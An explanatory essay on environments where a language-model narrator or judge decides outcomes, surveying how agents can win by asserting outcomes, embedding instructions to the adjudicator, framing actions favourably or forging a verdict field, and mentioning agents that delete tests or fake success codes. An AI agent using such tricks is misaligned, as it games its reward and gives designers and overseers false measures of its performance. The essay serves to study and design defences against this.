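# Agents that win by persuading a language-model narrator or judge

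## How a language model comes to decide what happens

In artificial intelligence research, an environment is the setting in which an agent acts. It determines the consequence of each action and usually returns a score at the end. A chess program or a driving simulator does this with fixed code, but a growing number of environments use a language model instead. The agent, normally also a language model, describes its actions in ordinary English, and a second model writes what happened or whether the agent finished the task. An adjudicator is any language model whose text determines an outcome or a score in this way. Much of an adjudicator's information about the agent's conduct comes from text that the agent wrote, so an agent can sometimes score well through its wording alone.

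Suppose a character in a text game stands before a locked vault and has to get the gold inside. One player writes "I try the lock". Another writes "I open the vault and take the gold". A third adds a note asking the narrator to rule in the player's favour. A traditional text adventure would match each input against a list of commands and check its memory to see whether the vault is locked, so no player could get the gold without finding the key. A language model can interpret all three inputs, and it has to decide what effect each one has.

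### Narrators, judges and simulated users

Adjudicators come in three kinds. A narrator reads an action and describes what happens next, such as whether the lock opens in the vault game. The role comes from tabletop role-playing games, and many papers keep their name for it, the game master. A judge reads a finished answer or the record of a whole run and returns a verdict, such as whether the character really got the gold. A simulated user plays the person the agent is serving, such as the vault's owner phoning an agent that takes bookings for a locksmith.

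Simulated users help decide whether an agent succeeds, though they rarely announce a ruling. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed across 375 enterprise tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The mean task reward moved by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it.

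Designers accept this dependence partly because nobody can list in advance everything a player might try on a vault (acid, a bribe, waiting for the guard to fall asleep). Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of tasks and divided them roughly by whether fixed rules could cover them. They used code to run Wordle, Minesweeper and four others that follow fixed rules, because they found it more reliable. They used a language model to run twenty questions, a city-guessing game, customer service and a murder mystery, where a sensible reply requires general knowledge. Some of these tasks also lack an exact answer that a program could match. A detective can word a correct accusation in many ways, so a judge has to read it.

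Hand-built environments are also expensive and cover too few situations for large-scale training, according to *EnvSimBench* (2026). In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents that write and run machine-learning experiments. Running each candidate solution requires an isolated machine and real computing time, whereas a language model can predict the results of many candidates at once. Using these predictions, with some corrections for the model's errors, made training three to four times faster. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a model that invents the environment's replies without access to the real test system.

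The saving depends on the model simulating accurately enough, an assumption that *EnvSimBench* describes as having had little scrutiny. Where researchers have looked, the errors tend to favour the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. Narrators show a similar bias. *PAYADOR* (2025), on role-playing games, describes models that satisfy the player's expectations even when this means changing the state of the world for no good reason, and without registering the change.

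### One turn in Concordia

Concordia is an open-source library from Google DeepMind for simulations run by a game master. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes a Concordia turn in enough detail to trace the vault example through it.

The game master stores the state of the world in a memory made of English sentences and in a set of grounded variables, which are quantities such as money or possessions that ordinary Python code tracks. Here the variables would record that the vault is locked and that the character holds no gold.

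A turn begins with the game master's components, small modules that each look after one aspect of the world. They bring their descriptions up to date and send the character whatever it can see, say a steel door with a lock. That is the observation. The game master asks the agent what it does next, and the agent answers with a sentence: "I try the lock". The components register the attempt, the game master gathers their descriptions into one text, and the language model reasons its way to an event statement, a sentence that fixes what happened. Vezhnevets and colleagues write this step as

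e ~ p( · | f(z), a )

where a is the attempted action, z the state of the components, f the function that turns that state into text, and e the event statement that the model p produces. Their example of the difference between a and e is a phone call. The attempt is "Bob calls Alice" and the event is "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond". The components then read the event statement and revise the grounded variables, new observations go out to whoever would have noticed, and the game master checks whether the episode is over.

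Scoring is the last step, and in the 2024 Concordia Contest the game master computed the scores too (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The 25 teams in the contest entered agents that haggled, organised strikes and negotiated alliances.

Two features of this loop leave room for persuasion. First, the agent's sentence a goes into the same text as the designer's description of the world, and the model writes its ruling from that text. Second, no special grammar marks a as an attempt. The 2023 paper gives "Alex makes breakfast" as an example of an intended action, and "I open the vault and take the gold" has the same form. Only a convention marks either sentence as a proposal.

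Grounded variables help up to a point. A component can reject a payment larger than the character's purse, because code can check the sum. But if the character took the gold according to the event statement, a component that updates from that statement will record the gold. Designers choose how much to leave to the model. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from a game master that decides freely to one tightly constrained by hard-coded rules, and the right point depends on whether the narrator is there to test agents, tell a good story or model the real world.

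### Three routes to an unearned success

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the environment measures success, without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) attributes it to rewards that only partly specify the designer's objective. In familiar cases from programming, an agent deletes the tests it should pass or exits early with a success code. When a language model adjudicates, the flaw is in how that model reads text, and an agent can exploit it in three main ways.

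An asserted outcome is a statement that something has already happened when the rules allow only an attempt, such as "I open the vault and take the gold". An embedded instruction is an order to the adjudicator about how to rule, like the note to the narrator. It is a form of prompt injection, which means putting instructions to a language model inside material that it should only process. In favourable framing, the player attempts an action without instructing the adjudicator, but adds details that make success seem expected. A player trying a lock might mention its age, the character's long career as a burglar and the soft click of the first pin.

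Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, tried all three in a game modelled on Dungeons & Dragons, where one language model vets each action before another narrates it. They took forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from too far away, and presented them in eleven ways, including false claims about the rules, appeals to a character's expertise and a forged copy of the data field in which the vetting model reports its verdict. They used ten prompts for each way and ran each prompt twenty times. The vetting model usually rejected the actions. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, accepted them much more often than Gemma 2, with 9 billion, so size alone did not protect against these prompts here.

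There is better data on the effect of framing. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a horror role-playing game whose rules state when a risky action needs a dice roll. They wrote each action in four styles and asked 22 models whether the player had to roll. When the player stated the action plainly, the models wrongly waived the roll 3.6% of the time. Playing down the risk, often with a flat claim of success, raised that rate to 6.8%, and a claim of expertise raised it to 9.6%. A plausible but irrelevant argument for why the action should work raised it to 17.1%, and to 43.1% for GPT-5.4, the worst case. The models made the opposite error, demanding a roll for a routine action, 0.08% of the time, though on a smaller set.

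These were phrasings that players use naturally at the table, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about agents that search for the most effective wording, as agents do during training. Framing is also awkward to defend against, because a narrator is supposed to take details into account. For example, a player who has found the key and says so should get into the vault.

### What persuasion earns

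In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the agent's parameters so that behavior with above-average rewards becomes more likely.

The designer has an intended world in mind, with its own transitions (what follows from an action) and its own reward. The agent never meets that world. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) puts the substitution formally: a real environment draws the next state and observation from the current state and the action, while a language model predicts the next observation from a description of the environment, the history so far and the action. Write J(π) for the score that an agent with policy π, its way of choosing actions, would expect in the intended world, and Ĵ(π) for the score it expects from the adjudicator. Training raises Ĵ. The difference

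G(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

is what the agent gains from the adjudicator's errors. A narrator that is equally generous to everybody has a positive G too, but that does not tempt an agent to change its wording. Persuasion earns the part of G that depends on how the agent writes.

In an example with invented numbers, an honest attempt at the vault's lock succeeds with probability 0.2, and the narrator rules on it correctly. The narrator accepts the bare assertion "I open the vault and take the gold" with probability 0.3. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

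| Action | Score from the narrator | Score in the intended world | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bare assertion | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The assertion never succeeds in the intended world because the character never touches the lock. Suppose the agent starts out using each sentence half the time. Over 1,000 runs, the narrator reports about 100 successes from honest attempts and 150 from assertions, so training makes the assertion more common. If the agent asserts with probability x, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.1x, which is highest at x = 1. The training curve would show the success rate rising from 25% to 30%, while the true rate fell from 10% to zero.

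More training will not fix this. Yang and colleagues split the score that a simulating model predicts into the true score, a bias and random noise:

r̂(τ) = r(τ) + b(τ) + ξ(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, the full record of a run. Over repeated rulings on the same run, the noise ξ averages out to zero but the bias b remains. The proven bound on how far the trained agent may fall short of the best possible score includes a term for this bias, which does not depend on the number of training steps. In the vault game, b is 0.3 for the assertion, however many runs the agent gets.

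An obvious remedy is to fine the agent for assertions that the narrator rejects. With a fine of c, an assertion is worth 0.3 − 0.7c, which drops below 0.2 once c exceeds 1/7 (about 0.14). A fine of 0.1 is too small because the assertion is still worth 0.23. In general, if the narrator accepts assertions with probability q and honest attempts succeed with probability p, the fine has to exceed (q − p)/(1 − q). This threshold rises quickly as the agent finds better wording. At q = 0.5 it is 0.6, and at q = 0.8 it is 3, three times the value of the gold. If the narrator also wrongly fines one honest attempt in ten, the threshold in the original example rises from 1/7 to 1/6. Lowering q to 0.2 would remove the advantage without any fine, which is one reason to rewrite a player's input as an attempt before the ruling, as Bicking (2025) does in the text adventure Intra.

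The fine does not apply to favourable framing, because a framed action is still an attempt. The worst outcome is an ordinary roll, so an agent loses nothing by adding a specious argument. If a roll succeeds one time in five and wrongly waived rolls count as successes, the averages from the Call of Cthulhu experiment give a success rate of about 23% for a plainly worded action and about 34% for the same action with a specious argument. With GPT-5.4 as the narrator, the figures are 27% and 55%.

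None of this requires an agent that intends to deceive. The training procedure uses only a sentence and its score, so it reinforces a hack as readily as a real solution. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the behaviour is a structural consequence of optimising a stand-in objective with a capable model, whatever the training choices. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), found a similar result with human judges. Training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more correct.

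Sometimes the agent wins without persuading anyone. In the city-guessing game of Tajwar and colleagues, an agent guessed Santiago de Cuba, and the model running the game replied that the correct answer was Camagüey. The agent thanked it and said it should have guessed Camagüey from the clues, but a separate judge still marked the run as a success. The researchers read 200 random successful runs by hand and found three that the agent had won through an error in the environment.

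## Deciding which outcomes an argument may settle

Some environments exist to test persuasion. An agent that haggles over fruit or recruits workers for a strike is supposed to win by talking, so the designer cannot forbid that altogether. Before writing any prompts, the designer has to decide which outcomes the agent may change by talking.

A player can talk her way to the gold in the vault game in at least three ways. She can tell the guard that the owner sent her to test the alarm, and the guard may open the door. Persuading a character like this is an ordinary event in the game's world. She can also tell the narrator that acid should get through the hinges, because an earlier scene established that they are thin iron. This is an argument that the plan would work, and a good narrator should consider it. Or she can use favourable framing, such as a speech about the burglar's long career,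 to get a success that the plan doesn't justify.

The speech about the burglar's career and the argument about the hinges look much alike, since both give a reason why the action should succeed. An umpire has to check whether each reason is true in the game and how much it bears on the result, because the two differ in both respects.

### Umpires with and without a rulebook

Military umpires have dealt with this problem for two centuries. In the 1820s, the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to determine what a cannon did to a line of infantry. Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale* that by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the tables were too slow. This version, known as free Kriegsspiel, demands a lot of the umpire, who according to opanalytics.ca needs to know all the potential outcomes and choose one that the players accept as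 fair.

Old complaints about rules persist. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes mixed results from games with strict rules and onerous adjudication. In the 2026 academic year, a few of the college's seminars tried using language models to speed up the rulings.

Epstein takes three terms from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpire determines it using professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may change. The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein also cites, argues that umpires are the dominant players in a game because they decide how moves turn out, and so control the reality that everyone else sees. If so, a player who can sway the umpire has some of that control too.

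### How a matrix game resolves an argument

Matrix games are built around argument. Chris Engle created them in 1988, according to Unpolished Dispatch's *Matrix Games aid scenario analysis* (2025), though opanalytics.ca dates them to the early 1990s. On each turn, a player proposes an action, states the intended result and gives reasons why it should work. Other players add reasons for or against. The umpire converts the balance of reasons into odds, and then someone usually rolls a die.

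Epstein used a version with explicit arithmetic. Each action comes with a claimed chance of success, s per cent, and a list of pros and cons. The rulebook then calculates

difficulty = round((100 − s) / 5) + 1

modifier = pros − cons, kept between −3 and +3

and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. (The player's resources can shift the modifier further.) A claim of 60% gives a difficulty of 9, which 12 of the 20 faces reach, so the chance is indeed 60%. With four pros and two cons the modifier is +2, a roll of 7 is enough, and the chance rises to 70%. Each unanswered reason is therefore worth five percentage points, up to a limit of 15.

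Several parts of this procedure limit how much eloquence can help a player. One objection from an opponent removes five points, however well the player argued. Reasons beyond the limit add nothing, and even the best argument can fail on the die roll.

However, the rule counts reasons without weighing them, so three weak pros score as much as three strong ones. More seriously, it takes s from the player. A player who claims 100% fails only on a roll of 1, and so succeeds 95% of the time without giving any reasons. Epstein notes that proper rigid adjudication uses tables that do not depend on the player's claim. The players in this exercise followed fixed scripts, so none of them could exploit the rule, but a trained agent would have a strong incentive to. Human players have a milder form of the same incentive. In *Expressing Uncertainty*, Jones points out that the odds in a matrix game depend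 partly on how well players express or hide their doubts.

Mouat's handbook on matrix games, which Epstein summarises, describes a better way to set the odds. Participants estimate them independently and reveal their estimates at the same time, and a small group uses the median. This limits the damage when one person falls for a speech. In one case from Epstein's experiment, four language models put an action's chances at 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75, for a median of 0.65. If a clever argument had raised the lowest estimate to 0.95, the median would have risen only to 0.70, while the average would have risen from 0.64 to 0.75.

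Some facilitators skip the die roll when an argument is good enough. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Entering the matrix doesn’t mean exiting from #wargames* (2019) quotes a description of matrix games that allows this. It saves time among friends, but it is a bad rule for training. If an honest attempt at the vault's lock has a 20% chance, the largest modifier an argument can earn raises it to 35%, while skipping the roll raises it to 100%. If the roll is always required and the modifier is capped, no wording the agent learns in training can add more than 15 percentage points.

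### Language models as umpires

Epstein tested how consistently language models rule. The material was 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epstein kept every action and every die roll the same and replaced only the adjudicator, so any changed outcome came from the ruling. In the semi-rigid condition, a model started from the rulebook's difficulty and could adjust the result within bounds, giving its reasons. In the free condition, it chose the difficulty itself. Two models then ruled on everything again, and this share of outcomes changed:

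| Model | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other made a difference only about three percentage points larger than the models' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. Giving the umpire a rulebook therefore mattered more for consistency than the choice between these two models.

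A designer who watches only the success rate could miss these reversals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight, from 271 to 279. The models' stated uncertainty didn't help identify the reversals either, because panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings. The amount of disagreement within the panel was also almost uncorrelated with whether it departed from the rulebook (the correlation was 0.02).

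None of this shows which rulings were right, because the exercise had no correct answers. The steadier, semi-rigid method is also vulnerable to persuasion, because the rulebook's difficulty came from the player's own claim. Gemini kept that difficulty in 92.9% of these rulings, so it would usually have accepted an inflated claim. In the free condition, the difficulty followed the players' claims much less closely. I expect that starting the model from a number the player cannot influence would keep rulings steady while making them less vulnerable to inflated claims, though Epstein did not test this.

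In training, a consistent preference for certain wording does more harm than this kind of noise. The Call of Cthulhu experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to that preference, and its results are a problem for anyone who wants a language model to run a matrix game. Players in a matrix game have to give reasons, and with 17 of the 22 models, a plausible but irrelevant reason was the most effective way to avoid a dice roll. This happened even though the prompt gave each model the true facts of the scene and told it to rule strictly on them.

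Newer models did not reliably make fewer errors. The overall error rate rose from 14.3% for GPT-5 to 18.2% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 7.2% for GPT-5.5. The two tested models built for extended reasoning did no better than other models in their families. Using a panel of models may not solve the problem either, because taking the median protects against one model's error but much less against a weakness that most of the models share.

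Actions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash led to errors 17.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those written by GPT-5.4. Part of the gap arose because Gemini's scenarios were harder even when the player spoke plainly. Still, a designer who tests a narrator against only one model's writing could badly underestimate the problem.

Chen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because human game masters disagree about how those attempts should turn out. Their error rates therefore cover actions like opening locks and making jumps, but don't measure how often a simulated guard gives in when a real one would not.

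### Evaluation, drama and simulation

Whether a narrator should reward a good speech also depends on what the narrator is for. In the 2025 Concordia design paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt a classification of role-playing games by Ron Edwards and distinguish three aims:

- An evaluationist wants to find out which AI system performs better, and needs balanced starting conditions, clear measures of success and reproducible outcomes.
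- A dramatist wants a compelling story, and may put narrative satisfaction ahead of consistent procedure.
- A simulationist wants a faithful model of some real process, with sound causes and predictions that can be checked.

The same software can serve all three, but the paper argues that each scenario needs one primary goal, because optimising for one goal means doing less well on the others.

Two agents might try the same lock with the same tools. One writes "I try the lock", while the other describes trembling hands and a promise to a dying partner. A narrator tuned for drama would be doing its job well by letting the second agent succeed, because that attempt makes a better story. But the result is useless as a test, because identical attempts received different scores. An agent trained on those scores would learn to write moving descriptions of its attempts.

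A dramatic narrator might also make a sound plan fail to give the story a setback. One of the design paper's suggestions for raising tension is to let an antagonist know about events in the third act while the protagonist does not, which would make a comparison between two agents unfair. Such choices can be appropriate in other settings. University XP's *what are matrix games* (2025) recommends matrix games to teachers partly because they favour narrative flow over rigid mechanics, which is sensible when the purpose is to get students arguing.

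The choice of aim also affects training data. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect data from a dramatist's scenario to suit models that write fiction, and data from a simulationist's scenario to suit models that need to understand cause and effect. Transcripts in which moving speeches open locks would be poor training data for the second kind of model.

A designer who wants both a lively story and fair rulings can use one model to narrate and another to judge, as Berlaimont and colleagues did in their fantasy game. Nine volunteer experts played it, and overall they responded positively when asked whether the rejections were legitimate. Most of them played fairly, so the study is weaker evidence that a separate referee can stop a determined cheat than that it can avoid spoiling the game. Most players also reported that the narrator often misunderstood what they were trying to do.

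### Persuasion in the Concordia Contest

In the Concordia Contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, persuasion was meant to affect the results. Agents from 25 teams faced five kinds of scenario: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed through the code they wrote around it.

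A language-model reward model scored the game master's outcomes. On a scale from 0 (the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario) to 1 (the highest), agents averaged 0.426.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. They defined persuasion as convincing others through reasoned dialogue. The average agent's expected score was ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion. Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model to infer each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. In that analysis, persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the baseline.

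The best agents may have been the best at convincing other characters, but the statistical model used only scores and labels. An agent that talked the other villagers into an alliance could end up with the same profile as one whose attempts the game master resolved too generously. Neither the paper nor its appendices report whether any agent swayed the game master, so the contest is not evidence that this did or didn't happen. One way to find out would be to replay the logged turns with each attempt reworded plainly and see which rulings change.

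The team behind one entry, peace_agent, described a strategy of manipulating opponents' reasoning by echoing and altering their stated actions, which exploited weaknesses in how language models learn from context. The targets were other players, so this was persuasion within the game. But a trick that works because the other merchant is a language model may not work against a human. A designer who cares about negotiation with people has to decide whether such a win counts.

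### Assigning each decision

The designer should choose the primary aim, walk through a typical episode, and list every point where a decision could change the world or the score, then ask what would settle each one if the game's world were real. Facts belong in the ground-truth state, a record in code or data that the adjudicator's prose cannot change by itself. Another person's choices should be made by a model that plays that person and receives only what the person could see and hear. For an uncertain physical event, the narrator can help estimate the odds, but code should randomly select the outcome.

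For the vault game, the list might look like this:

| Decision | What settles it | May argument change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vault locked, and who has the key? | Ground-truth state | No |
| Does the guard agree to open the door? | A model playing the guard | Yes, through what the player says to the guard |
| How likely is the acid to work? | The designer's starting odds, adjusted by the narrator | Yes, up to 15 points, for reasons that match the recorded facts |
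| Does this attempt need a roll? | A written rule about types of action | No |
| Does the acid work this time? | A die rolled by code | No |
| How does the scene read afterwards? | The narrator | Yes, but the prose changes no facts |
| Does the character have the gold at the end? | Ground-truth state | No |

The guard's row needs the most care. The guard should hear "the owner sent me" but not "the guard is completely convinced", which is an attempt to make his decision for him. The 15-point limit comes from Epstein's rulebook and is only a starting point. A game about engineering proposals might reasonably set a higher limit, particularly if an opponent can answer the arguments.

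Some scores will still need a judge, for instance if the agent also has to explain its plan well. Epstein recommends using code to score everything that can be checked mechanically, leaving the rest to the judge, and publishing the judge's share of the score. If the judge controls 15% of a score that adds up its parts, an agent can gain at most that 15% by persuasion, though this can still be enough to lift it over a pass mark or past a close rival.

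Counting how many rulings each conclusion depends on also helps. In Epstein's exercise, one finding rested on 190 rulings and survived the first run of every adjudicator. Another, which rested on 15, changed under four of the six alternative adjudicators and changed again each time a model repeated its own rulings. In the vault game, if an agent always gets in by talking to the guard, its success rate depends on one model's reaction to one kind of speech, so the designer should test the agent on several different guards before trusting that rate.

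## Recording attempts instead of claimed outcomes

A player who writes "I open the vault and take the gold" invites the narrator to write that the door opens. If the game then continues from the narrator's text, storing the vault's lock in code does little good.

### Why narrators accept the claim

Language models continue text, and after a burglar lifts gold out of a vault, a sentence about the weight of the bag fits better than one that puts the burglar back outside a locked door. Bicking, the programmer who made Intra, uses the term "narrative demand" for a setup that needs a particular conclusion. In his example, a player writes "I gloat after disarming my opponent", which only makes sense if the opponent has already lost the weapon. If the narrator goes along with the gloating, it also accepts that the player disarmed the opponent.

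Developers train models to be agreeable, which adds to the problem. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often give way when a player contradicts an established fact, putting apparent helpfulness ahead of consistency. It also points out that a model has no separate memory of the world and must work out the situation from the transcript on every turn. In a game made only of prose, the player's false claim is part of that transcript, and there is no separate record to contradict it. The paper offers these as likely explanations but doesn't test them separately.

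Bicking's (2025) review of the storytelling game Hidden Door describes play without such a check. The game keeps cards for characters, places and special objects, but seems to improvise nearly everything else. Bicking's character, an etiquette tutor, killed a giant slug with a salt shaker that no earlier scene had mentioned. Later the tutor told a companion that he had a plan, without saying what it was. Bicking typed "I implement my clever plan", and that succeeded too. But the game refused to let him tear out a monster's heart, and his attempt to seduce the monster with etiquette failed.

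Bicking's broader complaint is that players of such games win by steering the story until only success fits the plot. He calls this "Trope Chess" and finds it hollow as a game. For example, a player can get a vault open without claiming that it is open, by describing approaching footsteps and one remaining pin in the lock until failure would spoil the scene.

### How Intra resolves an action

Intra's first defence is to have the model help the game engine rather than the player. Chat models receive messages labelled with roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for requests and "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies. In Intra, the game engine takes the user role and asks the model to resolve an action or write a character's reply, with the player's words included only as material for that request. The more obvious design, putting the player's words in the user role, would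 lead the model to try to please the player. Intra's arrangement alone doesn't stop instructions embedded in the player's words, and Bicking says the game is very easy to hack with them.

Next, the engine has a model rewrite the player's input as an attempt before anything reacts to it. "Open the door" becomes "Player attempts to open the door". The model also rewrites input that dictates what other characters do. If a player types "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement", Intra changes it to "Player attempts to provoke a disagreement between Marta and Ama". It allots five minutes of game time to the attempt, which may or may not succeed.

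Speech and unobstructed movement take effect immediately. For anything less certain, the engine makes a separate call to the model with the situation, the attempt and a dice roll. The model has to answer a series of questions in order, which in shortened form are:

1. Is the action possible, and is the player the one doing it?
2. Is it trivially easy? If so, describe the success.
3. What happens if it succeeds?
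4. What happens if it fails?
5. What would make it easy or difficult, and how difficult is it?
6. Does it succeed, given the roll, the plot or other factors?
7. Do the instructions call for a tag?

Bicking uses this order to make the model commit early. It describes both success and failure before choosing a result, which he expects to make it more neutral.

An action's resolution can change the game's formal state only through the tags in the last question. Each room or character can supply a tag and the conditions for using it. In the opening room, for example, one tag removes the restriction on the door to the next room. If the model writes that this door slides open but leaves out the tag, the restriction remains. Most actions have no tag, so they add to the story and the characters' memories without changing any recorded fact.

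Bicking built the game Intra for fun, and he reports no measurements of how often players' false claims succeed. Two details would need to change in a training environment. Question 6 lets the model ignore the dice and decide "based on plot", so the demands of the story can influence the outcome, which the rest of the design tries to prevent. The model can also see the roll while it rates the difficulty, so it could call a task easy because the roll was low. It would be safer for the model to commit to a difficulty before code rolls the die.

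### Adding more structure

Intra's tags cover only a few events. Other game masters use code to handle more of the world, and they differ in whether they run the code or write the prose first.

*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan et al., 2025) describes two versions of a fantasy game called ChatRPG. The first relied on one large prompt, and many players found it too permissive. The second divides the work between two agents that act through function calls, structured requests that ordinary code carries out. One agent, the narrator, can call functions to wound a character, heal one or resolve a fight. For a fight, it supplies each side's chance of hitting and the severity of the damage, and the function returns the result. In the paper's example, a player swings at a guard's sword arm, hoping to disarm him. The function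 returns 12 points of damage, and the narrator writes that the guard winces but keeps hold of the sword.

The second agent, the archivist, reads the narrator's reply and updates the records of characters and places, so a false claim in the reply can become a recorded fact. In another example from the paper, a player tries to sneak into a barracks, and the narrator writes that the door is locked. The archivist then creates a record for the barracks that includes the locked door. If the narrator had let the player walk in, the archivist would presumably have recorded an open door. Function calls protect the state only when the code's result limits what the narrator can write, as it does in the fight.

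This order shortened the wait for players. An earlier design used a single agent that had to finish updating the state before it could reply. Twelve players compared the two finished versions, and most preferred the later one on overall enjoyment and perceived intelligence. But so much had changed between versions that the comparison can't show how much the function calls contributed. An environment for training agents can usually update the state first, because no person is waiting for the reply.

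PAYADOR puts the structured change first. It lists kinds of outcome instead of every possible action. *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with three kinds: an object moves, a blocked passage opens, or the player goes somewhere else. On each turn, the model reads the recorded state and the player's sentence, then proposes changes of these kinds. Code checks the proposals and applies the valid ones. Smashing a lock, picking it and using a key all lead to the same change, an unblocked passage.

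Eight people played two short scenarios, half of them in Spanish, with either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B as the model. All eight finished both. The code rejected one player's attempt to use an object that wasn't in the records, so it would have rejected the salt shaker too. But the model opened a locked cell for two players who answered its riddle incorrectly, although the correct answer was in the model's prompt. The code could check that the cell existed, but it left the model to decide whether the player had solved the riddle. Since the game already stored the answer as text, a separate comparison, by code or by a model asked only whether the two answers match, would be a better test.

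The structure also blocked some reasonable actions. In one scenario, players had to bring home a turtle that its owner calls Hojita. The model sometimes proposed moving "Hojita", and the code rejected the change because it listed the animal only as "Turtle". The code also always moved objects before it moved the player, so it couldn't carry out an action like walking to the kitchen and putting the turtle down there.

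Góngora and colleagues also describe two related designs. Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch built a game master for a *Labyrinth* role-playing game that maintains its state through function calls, and evaluated it in sessions played by language models. Xie and colleagues use one trained model to detect invalid actions and a second to write outcomes for valid ones. A separate checker has only one question to answer and doesn't have to continue the story. But its input still includes the player's words, and in the fantasy game by Berlaimont and colleagues, some models were much easier to persuade than others in the vetting role.

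| Design | What changes the state | Cost in freedom | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra | Tags that a room or character supplies | Few actions have lasting formal effects | One call to rewrite the input, another to resolve it |
| ChatRPG, second version | Function calls by a narrator and an archivist | Low, since the archivist can record almost anything | Low for the player, because the story appears before the records change |
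| PAYADOR with three kinds of change | Code, after checking the model's proposals | No improvised objects; nicknames and unusual orders can fail | Low, because one call can propose changes and narrate them |
| Separate validity checker | An outcome model, once the checker approves | Wrong refusals block good ideas | At least one extra call per action |

For training, the best starting point is PAYADOR's order, with Intra's rewriting step before it. If the game wrongly rejects a turtle, the agent loses a turn, and the designer can find the error in the logs and add the nickname. But if the game wrongly opens a cell, the agent earns a reward, and training will then make it better at opening cells that way.

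### How well models keep track of the world

Early tests of a simpler alternative, giving a good model the facts and telling it to respect them, were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and an action, and asked for the next state. The questions came from 31 games about everyday and scientific tasks. When something in the world should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole transition right at most 59.9% of the time. If errors were independent, a simulation with that accuracy would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten such steps without a mistake.

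GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effects of an action than the changes that then happened on their own. For example, it predicted that a tap would turn on more reliably than that the cup underneath would fill. With written rules in the prompt, it correctly predicted the player's score and whether the game was over 92.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% without them.

*EnvSimBench* found a weakness similar to GPT-4's in seven models from around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 400 test cases come from simulated business software, such as a system for managing investment funds. The models received the exact current state and the action's code, so they only had to work out what the code would do. In the main test, they answered without extended reasoning.

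The models left the state alone at least 99% of the time when the action should have changed nothing, but they produced the correct new state in only 10% to 23% of cases when it should have changed something. They did fairly well with one change (36% to 72% correct) but almost never got five right. The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole answer wrong and a few fields, such as clock times, were impossible to predict from the prompt. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a steep drop to strict scoring.

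These errors are also hard to notice. For four of the models, in cases with three or more changes where the new state was wrong, the message to the agent was still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. An agent would read that its order had gone through while the underlying records were wrong. The models often left out side effects, and in a game many side effects put the player at a disadvantage. Suppose a player pours acid on the vault's hinges. The door weakens, but the bottle is now empty, the fumes may trigger an alarm and ten minutes have passed. If the narrator updates only the door, the player keeps the acid, loses no time and avoids the risk of an alarm. So the model should identify the action, and code should work out its consequences.

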